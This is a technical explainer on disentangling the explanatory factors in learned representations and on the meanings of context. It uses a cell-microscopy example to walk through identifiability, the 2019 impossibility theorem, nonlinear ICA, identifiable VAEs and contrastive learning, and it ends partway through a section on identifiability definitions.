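# Separating Explanatory Factors and Representing Context in Learned Systems

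## What it means to separate factors and to represent context

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system turns raw input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, that later computation can use. Engineers used to decide by hand which measurements to take from an image or a sound recording, but a learned system works out from data how to produce the list. Researchers want to know whether the representation separates the different factors that produced the input, and whether the system takes account of the situation in which someone is using it. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the other, though authors often treat the two as a single question.

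### A cell, a drug and two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories test the same drug on the same kind of cell and photograph the treated cells under a microscope. The drug makes the cells take up less dye, so they look darker, and it shrinks the nucleus a little. Laboratory B has a weaker lamp than laboratory A, so all of B's pictures are darker. Anyone who sees a single dark picture has to work out how much of the darkness comes from the drug and how much from the lamp.

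The drug's effect and the laboratory's equipment are *factors*, the underlying quantities that jointly produce an observation. The *mixing function* is the process that turns their values into the picture, here through cell biology, optics and camera electronics. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes this set-up in general notation. A vector **g** holds the factors, the data **x** arise from **g** through a conditional distribution p(**x**|**g**) that may be complex and nonlinear, and a learned function r produces the representation **z** = r(**x**). The system has no access to **g** or the true mixing process, so **z** generally differs from **g**.

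An *autoencoder* is one common way to learn **z** without labels. Its encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. Bengio (2013) explains in *Deep Learning of Representations* that something must stop the autoencoder from simply copying its input, which would bring the error to zero without producing a useful representation. Designers can make the list much shorter than the picture, add noise to the input and train the autoencoder to remove it, or penalise representations that shift when the picture changes slightly.

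If *d* is the strength of the drug's effect and *l* is the brightness of the lamp, an autoencoder that compresses each picture to two numbers might learn (*d*, *l*). This representation is *disentangled*, because each factor has its own coordinate. The autoencoder might equally learn (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*), which is *entangled*, because changing either factor changes both numbers. The entangled representation loses no information, because half the sum of the two numbers is *d* and half their difference is *l*. A decoder can therefore rebuild the picture from either representation with the same reconstruction error.

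Suppose a scientist uses pictures from laboratory A, where the lamp never changes, to fit a simple rule that estimates the drug's effect from the first coordinate of the entangled list, *d* + *l*. The rule works there, but in laboratory B, where *l* is lower, it underestimates the drug's effect on every cell.

Bengio conceded that it is not obvious what counts as a factor, and suggested that factors are things someone could arrange to change one at a time. The dose and the lamp meet this test, but the overall brightness of the picture does not, since nobody can alter it without altering the drug's effect, the lamp or some other cause. Bengio also gave a working definition of a disentangled representation, as one from which a simple transformation (a linear one, say) predicts the factors, ideally using only a few entries of the list. The entangled list above meets the linear part of this definition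 but not the "few entries" part, because recovering *d* takes both numbers. The second part matters because, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* points out, definitions that let several factors show up in one dimension arguably miss the intuitive idea of disentanglement. A single factor may still need several numbers, as an object's position in space does, so a disentangled representation may give a factor its own group of coordinates.

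### Separating factors versus discarding them

Bengio, Courville and Vincent make the best-known case for disentangling in *Representation Learning* (2012), a review whose journal version appeared in 2013. Machine learning depends heavily on the choice of representation, and they hypothesised that this is because some representations entangle and hide the factors behind the data more than others. Their example is a photograph, in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact, so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object.

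A learner needs clues to separate these factors, and Bengio and colleagues pointed to two regularities in real data. Different factors tend to change independently of each other, and only a few tend to change at a time in a sequence of consecutive inputs. The time-lapse film from laboratory A shows the second regularity, since the cell changes from frame to frame while the lamp stays the same. Bengio and colleagues added that factors may have their own time scales, which could be another clue. A drug acts over hours, whereas the lighting in a laboratory might change only when somebody replaces a lamp. Building such an expectation into a learning method gives it an *inductive bias*, the general term for anything that makes a method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

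These tendencies can easily fail in an experiment. If laboratory A happened to handle all the high doses and laboratory B all the low ones, a weak lamp would always appear with a weak drug effect, and the data would give little evidence of two separate factors.

Disentangling is closely related to *invariance*. A feature is invariant to a factor when it stays the same as that factor changes. Someone who cares only about the drug could train a system until the lamp had no influence on its representation, leaving only *d*. That would be enough to grade the drug, but not to rebuild the picture or to warn a technician that the lamp in laboratory B is failing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the central difference is that invariance discards information, while disentangling keeps it and separates it.

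Their technical example was pooling, a standard step in image networks of the time. A pooling layer takes the outputs of one pattern detector at several neighbouring positions and keeps only their maximum or sum. Its output therefore stays the same wherever in that region the pattern appears, so the exact position is lost. Pooling helps a network recognise objects, but its designers have little control over which information it loses. In a video of people, each person's identity, action and pose relative to the camera may all be worth keeping, and a method built to remove variation is poorly suited to keeping them all.

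They therefore concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical, because it is hard to know in advance which variations a task will need, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks with different needs. If something has to be discarded, they would start with the directions of variation least represented in the training data. The argument weakens as more becomes known about how the features will be used. For example, a laboratory that will only ever grade this one drug loses very little by making its system ignore the lamp's effects.

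The early evidence was mixed. Bengio described a network that he, Xavier Glorot and Antoine Bordes had trained on unlabelled Amazon customer reviews. Some internal units had specialised in the type of product and others in whether the review was positive or negative. The separation was never perfect, so the researchers had to measure it by degrees. Bengio also reported an artificial image task on which deep networks and every other black-box method he and Caglar Gulcehre tried had failed. The task became feasible once they supplied a completely disentangled version of the input. First training a network on the raw images without labels did not disentangle the factors enough to solve it. The methods of the day did not reliably separate factors, and Bengio and colleagues left open which training objective would.

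### Making sense of data in an application domain

Andreas Holzinger, who leads a medical informatics research group at the Medical University Graz, took up disentangling as part of a broader programme for AI in medicine. In *Introduction to MAchine Learning & Knowledge Extraction (MAKE)*, Holzinger (2017) wrote that to reach "usable intelligence", a system has to learn from prior data, extract knowledge, generalise, fight the curse of dimensionality and disentangle the explanatory factors of the data. The curse of dimensionality means that data become sparser as the number of dimensions grows. For example, ten factors with ten settings each allow ten billion combinations, far more than a typical data set can cover.

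Holzinger has repeated this list many times, but has changed how its last item, disentangling the factors, relates to understanding the data in context. In the July 2017 version, an "i.e." equates disentangling the factors with making sense of the data in the context of an application domain. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, December 2017) gives the same five demands without the "i.e.", and its next sentence calls making sense of the data in an application domain a grand challenge that "still remains open". *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, April 2019) says that a system must disentangle the factors "in order to" understand the context, and that for the time being this requires a doctor's involvement. The tutorial slides for *From Interactive ML to Explainable AI* (Holzinger,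 2019) list understanding the data in context separately, as number six, but an "i.e." still ties it to number five.

These wordings make different claims. If disentangling is the same thing as making sense of the data, a system that separates the factors has done both, but if it is a means to that end or one of several requirements, the system has more to do. Holzinger and colleagues credited the list to the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who made the more limited claim that an AI can understand the world around us *only if* it learns to identify and disentangle the factors. That makes disentangling necessary for understanding, but it may not be enough.

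In the cell example, even the ideal representation (*d*, *l*) could leave something out. Its two coordinates are what Bengio calls anonymous variables, meaning they have no labels in terms that people use, so someone has to find out that the first one tracks the drug. Even if that coordinate is labeled, its value isn't enough to determine whether a given amount of shrinkage is a tolerable side effect or a reason to stop the trial. Shrinkage might be the purpose of a cancer drug but would be alarming with a hay fever tablet.

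*Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (Holzinger, 2016) illustrates the gap between separating factors and representing context with a technician and a mother of three who sort the cars in a showroom. The technician groups them by cylinder capacity and the mother by storage capacity, and both groupings are valid. A representation with one coordinate for the engine and another for the luggage space would serve both people, but it would not indicate which coordinate to use for whom. Similarly, a toxicologist and a microscope engineer would sort the same cell pictures differently.

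A system can also give usable answers without separating factors. Holzinger notes that doctors can often diagnose very reliably without being able to state the rules they follow. They draw on extensive knowledge of their field but don't explicitly break a case down into factors. Software could likewise keep an entangled representation and still give usable answers at both laboratories by applying a threshold that experts had set by hand for each.

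Still, it is sensible to link the two demands. Once the factors are separated, a person or a further learning step can use the relevant ones directly, and an expert can ask what would happen if one of them were different. That supports the "in order to" of 2019 as a claim about what helps, but it does not support the "i.e.". Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, is more cautious on both points. Biomedical experts need to examine the independent factors behind a result, Holzinger writes, but dependent factors cannot always be disentangled, and sometimes a human expert is needed to add an understanding of context. "Causability" is Holzinger's term for how well an explanation gives such an expert a causal understanding.

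### What "context" refers to

Part of the confusion is that researchers use "context" to mean at least three things, all of which appear in the cell example.

The *environment* is the set of conditions under which a batch of data arose, such as those in laboratory A or laboratory B. Moving between environments can create the problem that Bengio and colleagues call domain adaptation, where the quantity to predict stays the same but the distribution of inputs changes. A system that learned to grade the drug in laboratory A faces this problem in laboratory B. The brightness of the laboratory's lamp is a factor, with a value in every picture, while "laboratory B" is a label on a whole batch of pictures, which may differ from other batches in its lamp, its camera, its usual doses or all of these.

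*Task context* is the information in a prompt or in recent history that indicates a system's situation or task. Suppose a user shows a general-purpose model five pictures of untreated cells from laboratory B, then a picture of a treated one, and asks how strong the treatment's effect is. A capable model can use the untreated cells to estimate how dark pictures from that laboratory normally are, and correct for it without retraining. If the user instead asks whether the microscope needs servicing, the same pictures require a different answer. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, the system predicts an output Y from an input X and a task, P(Y | X, task), and different tasks draw on shared factors.

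*Application context* covers the purposes, practices and expert knowledge of the field in which people use the system. It includes what the trial is for, how much damage to a cell counts as harm, and what the laboratory will do with a positive result. Very little of this is visible in the pictures, however many there are. Holzinger's discussion of making sense of data in an application domain is mostly about this kind of context.

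A system can handle one of these kinds of context and miss the others. It may adjust perfectly to laboratory B's lamp without any information about what the trial is for. The distinction also matters when reading older assessments. In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues judged the best AI to be "still many miles away" from capturing context, by which they meant an intellectual grasp of the circumstances in which facts appear. Language models have since become good at picking up a task from a few examples in a prompt, so that assessment no longer holds for task context in general. How far it still holds for application context is a separate question.

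### When the data settle the matter

It is easier to prove results about separating factors than about understanding an application. The central notion is *identifiability*. Informally, a representation is identifiable when the data and the researcher's stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless changes such as swapping or rescaling the coordinates. The list (−3*l*, 2*d*) is as good as (*d*, *l*), because each factor still has its own number. Replacing (*d*, *l*) with (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*) is not harmless, because each number then mixes the two factors. If that list also reproduces every picture and satisfies every assumption, the factors are not identifiable, and more pictures of the same kind will not help.

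Researchers use "identifiability" for two different guarantees. *Statistical identifiability* means that repeated training runs arrive at the same representation, whether or not it matches the true factors. *Structural identifiability* means that training arrives at a representation that does match them. For example, ten runs from different random starting points might all return (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*), a representation that is consistent across runs but still mixes the drug (*d*) with the lamp (*l*).

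Statistical independence is an obvious candidate for the missing assumption. Well before deep learning, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers studying neural coding looked for a *factorial code*, a representation that keeps the information in the input and whose entries are independent. The probability of a whole list is then the product of the probabilities of its entries, so p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). If doses and lamps vary independently, (*d*, *l*) is such a code.

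*Independent component analysis* (ICA) has a similar aim and looks for directions in the data whose values are independent. In its basic form, it assumes that the mixing function is linear, meaning that each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors. Bengio and colleagues noted the resemblance to their own goal but doubted that a linear transformation could adequately describe how independent factors produce complex real-world data. Microscope pictures support this doubt, because moving a cell sideways changes which pixels are dark, and no weighted sum of a position and a brightness produces that change. When the mixing may be nonlinear, independence constrains the factors much less, and a later impossibility theorem shows that it cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions.

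## Why fitting the data does not determine the factors

Even if the drug's effect *d* and the lamp's brightness *l* vary independently, the scientists in the cell example may find mixtures of the two that are also independent and reproduce every picture just as well. A 2019 theorem generalizes this point. The theorem is narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, which is that *unsupervised* learning (learning from inputs without labels) cannot produce disentangled representations.

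### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Measure *d* and *l* as differences from their averages, and scale them so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that both follow a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they are independent. The probability density of a pair is then

p(*d*, *l*) = (1/2π) exp(−(*d*² + *l*²)/2).

The density depends only on *d*² + *l*², the squared distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of many pairs forms a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

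*a* = (*d* − *l*)/√2 and *b* = (*d* + *l*)/√2.

A cell with *d* = 1 and *l* = 0 moves from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). If the drug's effect rises to 2 under the same lamp, both *a* and *b* rise to 1.41, so (*a*, *b*) is entangled. Yet *a* and *b* are independent and follow the same bell curve as *d* and *l*. Apart from order and scale, (*a*, *b*) is the entangled list (*d* + *l*, *d* − *l*) from the first version of this example, so requiring independence has not excluded that list.

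The mixing function can absorb the rotation. Say that two measurements summarise each picture, the cell's darkness, equal to 2*d* − *l*, and the shrinkage of its nucleus, equal to *d*. Rewriting both in terms of *a* and *b* gives

darkness = 2.12*a* + 0.71*b* and shrinkage = 0.71*a* + 0.71*b*.

For the cell at (1, 0), both pairs of formulas give a darkness of 2 and a shrinkage of 1. They agree on every other cell too, because the new formulas undo the rotation and then apply the old ones. The scientists therefore have two complete accounts of their data. Both have independent bell-curve factors and predict the same pictures with the same frequencies.

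Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, a method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden quantities. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain it by counting. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. In the cell example, the two measurements supply two variances and one covariance, which are too few to determine the mixing function's four unknown weights. Many popular deep learning methods also assume Gaussian factors and so, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, have the same rotation problem.

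### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the trouble extends well beyond bell curves. Take two or more independent factors **z** = (z₁, …, zₙ) with a joint density p(**z**) = p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the possible values of **z** onto themselves, with these two properties:

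- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every value of **z**. A small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(**z**), so the mixing is complete.
- P(f(**z**) ≤ **u**) = P(**z** ≤ **u**) for every **u**. The mixed factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

For any process that produces data from **z**, a second process can produce the same data from f(**z**) if its mixing function first undoes f. If a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to **z**, that representation is entangled with respect to f(**z**). The method's only input is the observations, which have the same distribution under both processes, so they give it no basis for finding a different representation when f(**z**) are the true factors. The method must therefore fail for at least one of the two processes.

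The proof constructs f explicitly. For most distributions, f cannot be just a rotation. If two independent factors are uniform, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, their scatter plot fills a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, the second coordinate has only one possible value, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent and can be distinguished from the original factors.

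Locatello and colleagues get around this by taking a detour through the bell curve. They replace each uniform factor with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotate the resulting round cloud, and convert the coordinates back to percentiles. Three points show the effect of a 45-degree rotation:

| Original factors | As normal values | After rotation | Back on the uniform scale |
|---|---|---|---|
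| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Only the first factor changes between the first row and the second, but both final coordinates move from 0.50 to 0.76. Every step keeps the coordinates independent, and the last one restores the uniform distribution, so the final points fill the original square evenly.

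For other continuous distributions, the construction starts by converting each factor to its percentile and ends by converting back. With more than two factors, the proof uses a reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. There is a suitable reflection for every number between 0 and 0.5, so the construction gives infinitely many functions.

### The older result on nonlinear ICA

ICA can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian, because rotating non-Gaussian factors changes the distribution of the data, as in the diamond example. In a well-known predecessor to the 2019 theorem, *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that this guarantee fails when the mixing function is unrestricted. In that case there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than order and scale.

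Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying construction to Darmois in 1952. It works like a growth chart. A child's height depends on age, but their height percentile among children of the same age does not, because percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age. Age and percentile are therefore independent, and together they determine the child's height.

The scientists could do the same with their cells by keeping darkness as the first "factor" and replacing shrinkage with its percentile among equally dark cells. This would give them two independent numbers from which they could compute both measurements. But the first number would still be darkness, which both the drug and the lamp affect. Starting with shrinkage, or with some combination of the two measurements, would give a different pair. The numbers in each pair would be independent, so the scientists could not use independence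 to rule out any of the pairs.

The basic idea behind the 2019 theorem was old. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the theorem a "slight variation" on Darmois, and the paper that introduced it says it is "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello's doctoral thesis (2021), sets out the differences. The newer theorem allows randomness in the mixing, and it allows the data to have a different number of dimensions from the factors, as pictures do. The older result constructed alternative solutions without showing that they could be completely entangled with the original factors. The newer theorem does show this, so it applies directly to disentanglement, the property that deep learning researchers were trying to achieve.

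The 2019 theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Darmois's older construction already applies to both. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out that it produces independent components even when the true factors are dependent. They conclude that, for data points drawn independently from a single distribution, no fixed assumption about the factors' distribution is enough to identify them.

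### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data can reduce uncertainty only about things that affect the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same (about 69%) with μ = 1 and σ = 2 as with μ = 2 and σ = 4. With a million flips, we could estimate the ratio very precisely but still not distinguish these two settings.

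The cell pictures have the same limitation. An infinite collection would reveal the exact distribution of pictures, p(**x**), but (*d*, *l*) and (*a*, *b*) both imply that distribution. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with learning from labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case from the most similar labelled ones, approaches the best achievable accuracy as the number of examples grows. A method that has only unlabelled pictures and no suitable inductive bias has no comparable guarantee.

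The qualification "the same kind" matters because these arguments treat the pictures as separate draws from one distribution. A time-lapse film, or a set of pictures labelled by laboratory, contains information that such draws lack.

### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorem shows that no method using only unlabelled samples is guaranteed to separate independent, continuous factors for every possible data-generating process. A method may still succeed on a given data set. Locatello and colleagues wrote directly after the theorem that "this does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice", because real processes may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias can exploit. They kept this qualification in the longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

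*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) locates the difference between **z** and f(**z**) in the likelihood, the rule that gives the probability of an observation for given values of the factors. The distribution of the factors is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish them. In the cell example, (*d*, *l*) and (*a*, *b*) have identical bell curves but different formulas for darkness and shrinkage. An inductive bias can help by favouring one set of formulas over the other.

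Suppose a method favors solutions in which one of the two coordinates has no effect on the nucleus. The original formulas satisfy this condition because shrinkage does not depend on the lamp, but in the rotated formulas it depends on both *a* and *b*. Only rotations that leave *d* and *l* unmixed satisfy the condition, so the method recovers the two factors, up to order and sign, without labels.

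Suppose instead that the lamp warms the cells, so that shrinkage is *d* + 0.5*l*. The method can still find a coordinate with no effect on the nucleus, but its other coordinate is now proportional to *d* + 0.5*l*, a mixture of drug and lamp. The fit is just as good as before, so the scientists could not detect the mixing from it. They would have to learn about the lamp's heat some other way, for instance by changing the lamp and watching the nuclei.

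This is why Locatello and colleagues say that inductive biases are necessary in both the method and the data. The method's bias makes it settle on a particular set of solutions, and the data need matching structure so that those solutions are the true factors. The first requirement resembles statistical identifiability, and the second resembles structural identifiability. In the warm-lamp case, the method meets only the first requirement.

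The claim that unsupervised disentanglement is simply impossible omits these conditions, and it stems partly from short summaries, including the authors' own. The abstract of Locatello's thesis calls unsupervised disentanglement "theoretically impossible" without mentioning inductive biases, though the chapter on the theorem notes that it ignores structure that real processes may have. The 2019 paper also reported an experiment with more than 12,000 trained models in which the methods of the day did not separate factors reliably. That result is evidence about those methods and data sets, not part of the proof. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that represent the composition and geometry of atomic structures, describes the theorem more accurately as showing that inductive biases are necessary but not which ones help.

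Overreading the 2019 theorem also makes later successes look like refutations of it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) presents its results as a challenge to the "prevailing impossibility claims". It proves that unlabelled data can identify the factors if small changes in different factors always move the observation in perpendicular directions and some further conditions hold. For independent factors, one of those conditions is that at most one factor is Gaussian, which excludes the rotation example. This is an advance, but it is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which concerns processes without such restrictions.

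Whether the restriction holds depends on the data. In the original cell example, one more unit of drug effect changes darkness and shrinkage by (2, 1), and one more unit of lamp brightness changes them by (−1, 0). Two directions are perpendicular when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Here they add up to −2, because the drug and the lamp both alter darkness. The true factors therefore violate the restriction, and a method that enforced it on these two measurements could not recover those factors.

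## Assumptions that make factors recoverable without interventions

The scientists could not distinguish the mixtures *a* and *b* from the drug's effect *d* and the lamp's brightness *l* because they had only separate pictures from a single distribution and the mixing function could take almost any form. Factors become recoverable when researchers add information to the pictures or restrict the mixing function. Every such result depends on an assumption about how the data arose, so it matters whether a user could discover that the assumption is false.

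### Linear mixing of non-Gaussian factors

Linear ICA assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. A typical algorithm first *whitens* the measurements, replacing them with weighted sums of the measurements that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The true factors, suitably scaled, are also uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so the linear map from the whitened measurements to the factors must be a rotation or reflection. After whitening, the algorithm only has to find the right rotation.

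Suppose half the cells received the drug, and the lamp was bright for half the pictures in each group. Write *d* = 1 for a treated cell and −1 for an untreated one, and *l* = 1 for a bright lamp and −1 for a dim one. Rotating *d* and *l* by 45 degrees gives *a* = (*d* − *l*)/√2 and *b* = (*d* + *l*)/√2, which each take the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41. They are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so whitening does not rule them out. But whenever *a* is 0, *b* is 1.41 or −1.41, and whenever *a* is anything else, *b* is 0. So *a* and *b* are not independent and cannot be the factors.

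ICA algorithms often search for the least Gaussian directions, because a sum of independent factors tends to be closer to Gaussian than the factors themselves. One measure is the average fourth power of a coordinate with variance 1, which is 3 for a Gaussian. In the example it is 1 for *d* and *l* but 2 for *a* and *b*, so searching for the value farthest from 3 finds the factors. If both factors were Gaussian, the average would be 3 in every direction, and the search could not distinguish the factors from mixtures of them. A single Gaussian factor can still be recovered, because it lies in the direction that remains after the search has found the others.

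Users can partly check these assumptions by testing whether the recovered coordinates are independent. If they are still dependent, then the factors were dependent or the mixing was not linear. Independence is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because Darmois's construction also yields independent coordinates from nonlinear mixtures.

Accurate predictions cannot replace such a check. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) treats a predictor as a representation followed by a "head" that turns it into an answer. Suppose a network grades the drug from a representation containing only *d*. If *l* is added to the representation and the head ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation is no longer invariant to the lamp. Sevetlidis proves that a predictor's behaviour determines a property of its representation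 only if every admissible representation that gives the same predictor has that property.

### Factors that vary differently across environments

Go back to two Gaussian factors, and suppose that the scientists know which laboratory took each picture. In laboratory A both factors have a variance of 1. Laboratory B tests a wider range of doses, so the drug's effect has a variance of 4 there, while the lamp's brightness still has a variance of 1. The covariance of the rotated coordinates is

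cov(*a*, *b*) = (var(*d*) − var(*l*))/2.

This is 0 in laboratory A, where the rotation goes unnoticed, but it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in laboratory B. If the scientists assume that the factors are independent within each laboratory, they can reject *a* and *b*.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that also models how probable each representation is, which lets it generate new data. An ordinary VAE assumes one fixed distribution for the factors. The *identifiable VAE* lets the distribution depend on an observed variable **u**, such as the time, a class label or the environment, and assumes that the factors are independent once **u** is given:

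p(**z** | **u**) = p(z₁ | **u**) × … × p(zₙ | **u**).

The observation **x** is **f**(**z**) plus noise, where **f** maps different sets of factor values **z** to different outputs and does not change with **u**.

The theorem requires **u** to take at least *nk* + 1 values, where *n* is the number of factors and *k* is the number of quantities that describe how each factor's distribution changes. If only the variances of two factors change, *k* is 1 and three environments are enough. Ten factors whose means and variances both change require 21 environments. The changes must also differ from factor to factor. In the example, a third laboratory with variances (1, 4) would satisfy both requirements, but one with variances (9, 1) would not, because the lamp's variance would still be the same in all three.

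To see why this works, compare how probable the same picture is in the two laboratories. The mixing function stretches and squeezes probability in the same way in both, so its contribution cancels when one probability density is divided by the other. The lamp's contribution cancels too, because its brightness has the same distribution in both places. Leaving out the noise, which the proof removes in a separate step, the result is

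ln p(**x** | B) − ln p(**x** | A) = 0.375*d*² − 0.69.

Any other model that fits the data from both laboratories must give the same value for every picture, so *d*² must equal a weighted sum of the squares of that model's factors, plus a constant. A third laboratory in which the lamp varies more gives a similar equation for *l*². Smoothness conditions on the mixing function then exclude sums with more than one term. Each learned factor therefore matches one true factor, although the factors may be in a different order and each may be transformed separately.

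Khemakhem and colleagues proved that Gaussian factors stay mixed if only their means differ between environments. If laboratory B's lamps are dimmer on average than laboratory A's but vary as much, the means of *a* and *b* shift, but both coordinates still have a variance of 1 and remain independent. We therefore could not tell from the dimmer lamps alone which part of the darkness comes from the drug.

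Knowing the environment can therefore make the factors recoverable. If the scientists pooled the pictures and threw away the laboratory labels, *d* and *l* would still be independent, but the 2019 impossibility theorem would apply to the pooled data. The exception is linear mixing, where linear ICA would work because the pooled drug effect combines a narrow and a wide bell curve and is therefore non-Gaussian. Here somebody supplies the context as a label, so the system does not have to infer which laboratory it is in. The label carries no information about what the trial is for.

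In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, Khemakhem and colleagues found that the learned factors had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed on the same data. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the authors later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

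The independence assumption is a more serious restriction. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, this kind of model cannot capture dependencies between factors that remain once **u** is known. For example, dose and lamp output would be dependent if a laboratory ran its high doses in the morning, before the lamp had warmed up.

Users can test some of these assumptions. They can photograph the same slide in every laboratory to see whether the cameras differ, which would mean the mixing function changes with **u**. They can also hold out one laboratory's data from training and check whether the recovered factors are independent there. But they usually do not know how many factors there are, so they cannot be sure they have enough environments.

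### Pairs of views that share some factors

The scientists could instead photograph each cell twice, with a random lamp setting each time, so that the brightness changes between the two pictures while the drug's effect stays the same. *Contrastive learning* uses such pairs to train an encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same thing and dissimilar ones to views of different things. Without the second requirement, the encoder could give every picture the same representation.

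von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved what this can recover. They call the factors that never change within a pair *content*, **c**, and those that may change *style*, **s**. The two views are **x** = **f**(**c**, **s**) and **x̃** = **f**(**c**, **s̃**). In their version closest to common practice, the encoder **g** has one output between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimises

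E‖**g**(**x**) − **g**(**x̃**)‖² − H(**g**(**x**)).

The first term is the average squared difference between the representations of a pair. H is the entropy, which is largest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. Standard contrastive training approximates this objective when it has many dissimilar examples to compare.

At the minimum of the loss, **g**(**x**) is the same for both views. It cannot depend on style, because every style factor changes in some of the pairs and would change the output too. Maximising the entropy prevents the encoder from dropping any content, since that would leave part of the output space unused. The encoder therefore learns an invertible function of the content alone.

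Unlike earlier multi-view theorems, this result does not require the factors to be independent. Content may even influence style, for example when a technician turns up the lamp for darker cells. But the guarantee is also weaker, because it covers the content only as a block. If the pairs share both the drug's effect and the cell's age, the representation may mix the two in any invertible way. The encoder also discards the style, which makes this a case of invariance in the sense of Bengio, Courville and Vincent.

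Tests for leftover style are hard to interpret when style depends on content, because the content itself then carries information about the style. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content on average. It explained only about 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, 37% when factors depended on each other within the content and within the style, and 80% when style also depended on content. The 80% therefore does not show that the encoder failed.

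In practice, the second view usually comes from cropping the first or changing its colours with software. This is risky if the edit does not match a real change in a factor. In the earlier example, the lamp warms the cells, so shrinkage is *d* + 0.5*l*. If the scientists take two photographs under different lamp settings, shrinkage changes between them and the encoder has to find *d*. If they only brighten a copy of one photograph, shrinkage stays the same and the encoder can keep *d* + 0.5*l* as content.

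von Kügelgen and colleagues saw a similar problem with rendered images of seven kinds of object. When they changed the hues in the scene before rendering it, a simple classifier could read the kind of object from the representation perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image, the classifier's score fell to 0.42. Combining colour distortion with small crops brought it back to 1.00. The choice of edit defines what counts as content, and they warn that this matters particularly in medical imaging.

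In a different theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved that contrastive learning recovers all the factors, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the factors of the second view scatter around those of the first equally in all directions. Two photographs of one cell violate this condition, because the lamp changes and the drug's effect does not. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues point out in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) that nobody can verify the condition without access to the true factors. Keeping content fixed is easier, at least for users who produce the pairs themselves and know what they changed, but even they have to guess how many content factors there are. An encoder with too few outputs keeps only a mixture of the content, and one with too many uses the spare outputs for style.

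### Mixing functions that nearly preserve distances

The remaining approaches use ordinary unlabelled data and restrict the mixing function. Nelson and colleagues also give exact definitions of the two kinds of identifiability introduced earlier. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two training runs that reach the lowest possible loss, and let **u** now stand for the true factors behind each observation. Choose a set of harmless transformations T, such as rotations, or reorderings and changes of sign. The representation is

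- *statistically* identifiable up to an error ε if some T makes ‖f − T∘f′‖ ≤ ε, so that the two runs nearly agree;
- *structurally* identifiable up to an error ε if some T makes ‖T∘f − **u**‖ ≤ ε, so that every run nearly matches the true factors.

The double bars stand for the largest difference over the data. Earlier definitions mostly required exact agreement, which real networks do not reach.

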